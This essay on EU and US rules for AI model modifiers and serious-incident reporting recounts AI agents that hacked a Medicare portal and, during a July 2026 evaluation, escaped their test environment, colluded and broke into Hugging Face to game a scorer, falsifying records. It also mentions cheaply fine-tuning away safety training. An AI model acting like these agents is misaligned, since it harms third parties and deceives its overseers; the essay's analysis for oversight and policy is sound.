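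A smaller open-source provider can also lose its exemption because of its contract terms. The European Commission doesn't treat a licence as free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

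Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose the San Francisco company trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at 10^25. If the Lyon firm fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^24 operations, it uses about 7% of the original amount and stays well below the threshold.

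Even a fine-tune using 7% of the original training compute would be enormous. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of a model's parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier would need roughly a third as much data as the original developer used to meet the criterion. If the original training data came to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the threshold would be 5 trillion, and the 7% fine-tune would need 1 trillion. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of clinical notes would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/150,000 of the original compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

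If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the rule uses a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A fine-tune of 4 × 10^24 operations would exceed it, despite being far below the true threshold of 10^25. The Lyon firm could become a provider because the San Francisco company kept its training compute secret. Training compute isn't on the Commission's list of what downstream firms receive, so a firm planning a large fine-tune should ask for it.

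Orrick observes that the guidelines also leave unclear whether successive modifications count together. Six fine-tunes of 2 × 10^24 operations each add up to 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold even though no single fine-tune does. Orrick recommends keeping a running total, which is sensible because a firm could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting its work into stages.

A modifier that becomes a provider needs to cover only the modification and its data in its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

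Orrick suggests that a firm may become a provider by releasing a modified model under its own name, even if the change is small. In the Commission's view, the Dublin company would also become a provider if it built an app for European hospitals on a model from a Singapore developer that clearly bars any use of the model in the EU. It would then have to provide a summary of the model's training content, even though it has never seen the training data.

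The one-third rule appears not to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's legal update *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026 but describes the criteria of the 2025 edition. In late August 2026, the Swedish version of the European Commission's official download page, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still offered only that edition.

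### A cheap fine-tune that removes the safeguards

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to which modifications are most worrying. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which a team cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models, and experiments in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

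Suppose somebody fine-tunes the San Francisco company's model so that it no longer refuses dangerous biology questions, using 3 × 10^20 operations, or 1/100,000 of the original compute. If the one-third criterion were the only test, the modifier would clearly not be a provider.

The guidelines call the threshold of a third of the compute only an "indicative criterion". The test includes whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and a model that has stopped refusing to help with pathogens seems a clear example. The Commission's General FAQ is less precise and says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the threshold. The guidelines should carry more weight, because they contain the full reasoning and the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. But they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative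 interpretation.

Each company's duties then depend largely on who controls the weights. If the Lyon firm only sends training examples to the San Francisco company, which fine-tunes the model on its own servers, the San Francisco company may count as the modifier. The guidelines mention control of the weights as an important factor. The San Francisco company can also do the most to prevent harm, because it can reject the examples, test the fine-tuned model before switching it on, and run a separate filter that fine-tuning doesn't affect. In any case, it has a duty to the Commission to assess and mitigate the risk adequately, since its obligations extend to risks from the model's use.

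The position is less certain if the Lyon firm received a copy of the weights under licence. If the change is significant and the firm puts the modified model on the market, it must meet all the duties for a model with systemic risk. A small firm could hardly do so with a model that had lost its safeguards, so in practice it would have to restore the safeguards or abandon the release. If the change isn't significant enough, Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, which didn't make the change and may not know about it. The guidelines don't say this expressly. The provider therefore has a strong reason to use its contract to demand reports and restrict fine-tuning.

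When anyone can download a model's weights, the person who modifies it may be an anonymous hobbyist who gives the altered model away. Someone who isn't acting in the course of business may not be placing anything on the market, and would then have no obligations as a provider. The San Francisco company's main chance to address the risk was before release, and it can't plausibly call the removal of safeguards unforeseeable. The European Commission justifies shifting duties to large modifiers partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk. By the same reasoning, a provider should be expected to plan for small, cheap changes that researchers have already demonstrated.

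An alternative is to measure the change in the model's behaviour. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, considers comparing a model's abilities or its answers to individual questions before and after a modification. If the San Francisco model refuses 97% of dangerous biology requests and the altered version refuses 5%, the comparison would show a change that the compute figure misses. The study warns that it is hard to set thresholds for when an altered model counts as a new one. Testing every fine-tune would also be expensive. Requiring only a short test of a few dangerous abilities, and only for modified versions of models with systemic risk, would avoid much of that cost.

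### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The one-third rule applies to models. Article 25 sets a separate test for high-risk AI systems, such as many tools that screen job applicants. In the 2024 wording on SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the system's provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

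The last of these does not depend on the amount of computing. Schnurr gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chat system to a tool that ranks job applicants. Even if the company does not alter the model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is a high-risk use.

Whether a change is a substantial modification depends first on whether the original provider foresaw it in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it for internal promotions, adds attendance records and has it analyse videos. If the vendor hadn't foreseen these changes, the retailer has probably become the provider. The outcome is less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the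 vendor supplied, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. A vendor can avoid repeated assessments by anticipating many such changes at the start, but then it has more to assess before its first sale.

Everyday use raises the most difficult cases. For example, it is unclear whether an employer becomes a provider when its personnel department uses a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but people still rank them. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers and undermine the Act's risk-based approach. CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which his paper appears, and companies like them would benefit from a high threshold. His point still seems right when the assistant only summarises CVs, but it is weaker once staff rely on its comparisons to decide whom to interview,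 because applicants then face much the same risk as from a purpose-built tool.

The original provider also has some control over this through its product descriptions. Mayer Brown reports that, under draft guidance of May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. A provider of a general assistant therefore has good reason to write "not for recruitment or medical diagnosis" in its instructions.

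When Article 25 makes a new company the provider, the original provider must normally cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the new one needs. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such an exclusion may therefore have the least help just when it has taken on the most demanding duties. This is fair to the original provider, but it doesn't protect the applicants or patients.

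Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs. The Dublin company could argue that the model is such a component. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Mayer Brown's summary of the final amendments mentions no such change, so the proposal may have been dropped in later negotiations. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the value chain in June 2026.

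### Should the law regulate downstream developers directly?

Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, including firms that add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in many steps. Scaffolding can make a model much more capable without further training, so a rule based on training compute can't account for the gain.

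The argument for direct regulation is that a duty on the original provider achieves little if the next company can undo the safeguard. The original provider also can't predict every modification. The Lyon firm might improve the model's performance in biology for a good medical reason and unknowingly make it more useful to someone developing a weapon. Only the Lyon firm would know what data it had added. A regulator with no power over the firm could do little more than press the San Francisco company, which might no longer control the copy.

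The main objection is the number of downstream developers, who range from individuals to large corporations all over the world. Most of their modifications are harmless. If 10,000 firms fine-tuned a model and ten of them raised the risk appreciably, a general duty to assess systemic risk would require 9,990 unnecessary assessments. Many small firms would also lack the information about the original model needed for a proper assessment. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest criteria that would limit any direct duties to developers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those developers might have to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents.

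Duties on the original provider are easier to enforce because there are few such companies and they have money and expertise. The law could require them to limit what customers may fine-tune and to make their safeguards harder to remove. This approach suits models that the provider hosts, but a provider facing penalties for its customers' changes may forbid too many of them. For example, it might block a university's experiment on how a model fails. The approach also has little effect on copies the provider has already distributed.

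Contracts can supplement these duties but not replace them, because they bind only the parties and a provider may not enforce them against a large customer it doesn't want to lose. Liability extends to people outside the contract, and it doesn't require a regulator to examine thousands of firms in advance. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could clarify how existing tort law, the law on compensation for harm, applies to downstream developers. But a court acts after somebody has suffered harm, the victim may be unable to prove which company caused it, and the Lyon firm couldn't pay for the damage from an epidemic. The Commission's guidelines don't decide such cases because they concern only the AI Act, not liability.

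Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original providers and downstream developers, and including modification risks in the rules for original providers. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers if their modifications could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That order seems right for hosted models, but waiting is harder to justify once others have a model's weights, because researchers have shown that removing safeguards can be cheap.

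A narrow rule could deal with this without burdening ordinary fine-tuning. It could forbid anyone who deliberately removes a model's protection against the gravest misuse from distributing the modified version, if the model is one with systemic risk, with an exception for controlled research. The Lyon firm could comply by running a short safety test before and after its work. An anonymous developer might ignore the rule, so the rule would also need to require hosts to remove such copies once they know about them. Some copies would survive on private computers, but fewer people would find them.

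## Serious incidents: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

If a model contributes to a death or a break-in, its provider may have to tell the authorities, even if another company built the app involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws, which define incidents much more narrowly.

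### Serious incident, critical safety incident, near miss

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
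- serious harm to property or the environment.

The three states use the term "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, lists four categories. The first covers anyone accessing, altering or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is the only one that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

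The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Wei and Heim distinguish near misses from hazards, which are flaws in a system that could hurt someone in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

If the Dublin company's app tends to confuse two drugs with similar names, that tendency is a hazard. If the app recommends the wrong drug and a nurse notices, the error is a near miss. If the patient takes the drug and dies, it is a serious incident in the EU, but not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far short of a catastrophe. Conversely, a model hiding its actions from its developer's monitors may be a critical safety incident in those states even if it causes none of the harms on the EU's list.

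### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Article 3(49) covers incidents involving AI systems, but the San Francisco company provides a model. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, still requires the company to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Taken literally, the two articles are hard to reconcile, because a model harms people only as part of a system such as a chatbot or an app.

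Under the Code, a provider must report a serious incident if its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly. If the wrong drug recommendation came from the San Francisco company's model, the company must report the death even though someone else owns the app.

The Dublin company has a separate duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules. The draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (European Commission, 2025), leaves out the model provider's duty. Once both duties apply, the authorities could receive two reports of the same death, on different forms, from companies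 that each know only part of what happened.

The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's list of harms doesn't mention. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict, so a company whose agent broke into a server without harming anybody's health, rights or property could argue that it owes no report. Such cases will probably be rarer than they sound, because most breaches expose personal data or damage something. A provider that hasn't signed the Code would have a stronger argument than a signatory, which has committed to reporting such breaches.

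### Commitment 9, from discovery to archive

If the San Francisco company deletes its agents' logs after 30 days and a hospital notices the harm after 45, nobody may ever find the cause. Under the Code, signatories should therefore have processes in place before any incident to keep relevant information.

To find incidents, the company considers the methods it already uses to monitor its models. Measure 9.1 also requires it to review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must tell users, modifiers and app developers about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the company or the authorities.

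Measure 9.2 lists nine items that the company must record and report, as far as it knows them:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm and the victims;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed;
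9. any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report covers only items 1 to 7, since a root cause analysis can take months. If the company doesn't yet know something, it records that in the report. The deadline depends on the harm.

| The model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
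| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A break-in probably has a shorter deadline than a death because it may still be going on, and a quick warning lets the authorities limit the damage, while it can take time to learn that an app was involved in a patient's death. The word "irreversible" is harder to defend. A six-hour power cut can be very serious, but a company could argue that the two-day deadline doesn't apply because the power came back.

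While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company has some influence over when the 60 days begin, though it must keep sending interim reports until then. It can combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period, but must meet the deadlines for the first. It keeps the documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

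### When the clock starts

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the day of the harm. The duty to report also applies if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

Suppose a wrong command destroys several transformers at a Spanish grid operator on 3 May. The next day, newspapers blame an unnamed AI agent. On 10 May, the operator sends the San Francisco company logs showing that the agent ran on the company's model. The company has until 12 May to report the incident, even if it needs until August to find out whether the agent gave the command or was just running at the time.

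Starting the reporting deadline when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it a reason not to look, and the main protection against this is the duty to search for incidents. The Code also does not specify whose awareness counts. An engineer may see from a log that the model was involved a week before anyone tells the legal department. Under a two-day deadline, the report would then already be late if the engineer's awareness counts, but not if only the legal department's does. A careful company would count from the engineer's discovery.

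On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow Commitment 9, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) says the Commission's aim is consistent and transparent reporting. The AI Office can compare incidents at different companies much more easily if every report describes the chain of events in the same place and in similar terms.

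### The three states

The reports that states require are far shorter. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. California requires the same four items, and the list in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* closely matches them.

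Reporting deadlines differ more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15-day one. Illinois also chose 72 hours. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, that period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

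| | EU, under the Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Trigger | Serious incident involving the model; reasonable suspicion is enough | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California | Same definition as California |
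| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, likewise | 24 hours, likewise |

California and New York allow, but don't require, a developer to amend its report when it learns more. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, though the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could mean that incident reporting doesn't begin until 2028.

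A federal reporting rule could eventually replace some state reporting requirements. California may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and New York has a similar option. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

### One breach under four regimes

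Suppose the San Francisco company's next model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so all four regimes cover it, and that the Illinois reporting duty has begun. In June 2027, without being told to, a customer's agent running on this model breaks into the network of an Austrian hospital group and copies the staff rosters. At 10 a.m. on Monday 7 June, the company's investigators match the attack to the agent's logs.

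In the EU, this is a cybersecurity breach. If it is serious, the first report is due by Saturday 12 June. Weekends presumably count, because the Code says "days" here and "business days" elsewhere. If the company reports on that Saturday and the incident is still unresolved, it must send an update by 10 July. If it resolves the incident on 1 August, the final report is due by 30 September.

The company does not have to report the incident to any of the three states. Nobody has been injured, the damage is well below $1 billion, and the agent got past the hospital's defences without deceiving its developer.

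Suppose the agent also disables the monitors on a ward and a patient dies. The EU deadline stays at five days, because the breach has a shorter deadline than the death. The state deadlines depend on whether the agent acted against its user's instructions. If it did, this is probably a loss of control that caused a death, although SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". The report would then be due by 10 a.m. on Thursday 10 June in New York and Illinois, and by 22 June in California. If other patients are still in danger, the company must alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday morning.

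But if a criminal directed the agent throughout the attack, nobody lost control of it, and the death of one patient falls far short of the more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk. The company would then not have to report the attack in any of the three states.

### The Medicare portal

The clearest real example of delay comes from Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Accounts differ on the date because it was 18 June in San Francisco and early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of what followed, drawn from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

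The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing an inbox for the public to report security flaws. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

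OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but concluded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and so had written to technical contacts.

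OpenAI's reporting seems to have improved. It told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, a speed Kwon attributed to new real-time monitoring. By October, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The company says it would welcome a mandatory reporting regime, which the Australian government is considering.

If the portal had been European and Commitment 9 had applied, a first report would have been due by 17 August. That assumes the breach was "serious", which the Code doesn't define here. Australian officials rated the impact as low, but a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a government server is serious by most security engineers' standards. The Code would have done little about the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, because no deadline runs until the company is aware. It also wouldn't have required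 OpenAI to tell the agency that runs the portal. A victim that can still fix the flaw should surely hear first, but Commitment 9 directs reports to the AI Office and other authorities, not to victims, and SB 53 has the same gap.

### Harm or information as the trigger

People can usually tell whether a harm-based trigger has been met, because a death or a ruined electrical transformer is hard to overlook. The drawback is that governments learn about a model's dangers only after it has caused harm, and they may already have heard about the incident from the press.

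Arnold and Llerena make this objection to the state laws, which arguably didn't require a report even of the break-in at Hugging Face. They also find the one category that doesn't require harm almost unusable, because a developer often can't know whether a model deceived it, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, until somebody has investigated. Reports are supposed to produce that knowledge, so requiring it beforehand makes little sense. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

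Their test is better aimed but vaguer. A company that doesn't want to report can always say it learned nothing new from an event, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories through rules. A list of concrete events would work well here: an outsider copies the weights, an agent leaves its test environment, or a filter's success rate drops below its stated minimum. These events are as easy to recognise as an injury and can happen long before one.

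### Near misses, blame and confidentiality

Near misses are useful because they are more common than serious incidents. A provider can't learn much from comparing two serious incidents a year, but comparing two hundred near misses might show that most began with the same careless permission setting. Under the Code, providers report near misses to the AI Office mainly as supporting evidence, under the ninth item of a serious incident report. A provider that has only near misses need not file an incident report, although it may have to reassess its framework.

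Making them all reportable to the AI Office would create a different problem. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, and they distinguish systems meant for learning from those meant to hold people accountable. Few systems do both well, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report their mistakes. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

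Accepting reports through several channels also captures more incidents. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the aviation authority's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Information about AI incidents is at least as scattered, and Wei and Heim find that existing public databases lack industry support and often omit the details needed to prevent a repeat. California has made a modest start with a portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially.

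To make companies less afraid of reporting, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this with data-breach notifications under EU privacy law, which don't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because a company that files an honest root cause analysis has to describe how its own safeguards failed, and the Code's statement doesn't stop the AI Office from using that description to start an inquiry.

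Full immunity would go too far, since a company could then escape any penalty by confessing quickly. A better rule would treat prompt reporting as a strong reason for a lower fine and concealment as a reason for a higher one. If Kwon was right that nobody else might have found the breach in the Medicare case, OpenAI brought a month of bad headlines on itself by disclosing it, albeit late, and a less scrupulous company would conclude that it should keep a breach secret.

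Confidentiality encourages candour too, but it limits who can learn from a report. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will instead publish anonymised totals, the first of which are due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful would reveal who was involved. Sharing reports among authorities avoids some of this difficulty. New York's regulator may pass reports to other government bodies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the EU to exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. They also want governments to be able to warn companies that use the same vulnerable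 software, which can be done without naming the provider that discovered the flaw.

### The case against reporting too much

Every report takes time from people who may still be trying to stop the incident, and the regulator's staff have to read it. Suppose each of the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified had been the victim of a separate serious incident in the EU, and each case had stayed open for ten weeks. With an initial report, two updates and a final report per case, OpenAI alone would have sent 400 documents to the AI Office, which has about 40 people working on AI safety. Combining similar incidents would reduce the number, but staff could still miss an important report among the routine ones.

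Vague triggers make this worse, because a company that fears being penalized for not reporting will report anything that might qualify. A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to make them less thorough.

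These are good arguments against requiring long reports about everything, but weaker ones against requiring short reports about more events. The states require only very brief reports, but for a very narrow set of events. This seems a mistake because, as Arnold and Llerena argue, a light requirement can reasonably cover many more events. A company could send a few lines immediately when an agent leaves its test environment, and follow with a full investigation only if the event proves severe or an official asks for one. Lesser events could go in a periodic summary, which would let a regulator see patterns without opening a file for each event.

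## Models in testing and internal use: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Most of a provider's duties are written for models that customers can already use. The Hugging Face incident happened before that stage, while OpenAI was testing models on its own computers. Because the rules don't fit the incident well, it is a good test of them.

### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models find and exploit security flaws in software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to see everything they could do. Without being told to, agents running on these models got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

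According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 joined the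 attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal server, and shut it down |
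| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's agents had caused it. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents three days later, when credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face already knew were stolen.

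Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Alarms had gone off, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about a message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What OpenAI changed, and who checked

OpenAI shut down the evaluation, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It then restricted internet access across its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing an escalation procedure that sets out who may stop a test, who tells affected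 outsiders and who approves a restart. This procedure most directly addresses the failures of May and June, because somebody had seen the problem in both cases.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the next incident will be a fairer test of it.

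Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating the incident on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so nobody independent examined why the tests resumed on 7 July.

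OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal mandate would have had less reason to worry about this.

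### Did the state laws require a report?

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so only California's could have required a report in July. Arnold and Llerena compare the incident with each part of the definition that all three states share. Without injuries or enormous damage, only the category for a model that deceives its developer could apply, and only if every element of that category were present.

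- **Deceptive techniques that subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information, so this is arguably met. But perhaps they simply used every means available, and in July outsiders couldn't tell whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This is arguably met too. ExploitGym was meant to bring out hacking ability in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company.
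- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to establish. Better hacking makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in a model, and an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm is a long way from mass casualties.

METR's findings, published a month later, strengthen the case for deception. The agents did extensive research on how to falsify or delete their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read those records. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

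OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which would be hard to reconcile with an argument that the catastrophic risk had not materially changed. California's officials nevertheless concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Even if they had decided otherwise, the law would have required a report of only a few lines.

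### Did the AI Act?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to do so but may not require reports of future incidents. That depends on whether the Act lists the harm and covers the model.

The harm probably qualifies, although DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition vague or undefined. Losing control of production servers and private code could be serious harm to property, and if the agents read personal data, they may also have infringed rules that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI also had reason to report because, as a signatory of the Code, it had committed to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. It connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. Commission officials say the company told them before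 the public announcement the next day, which would meet the five-day deadline if that deadline applied.

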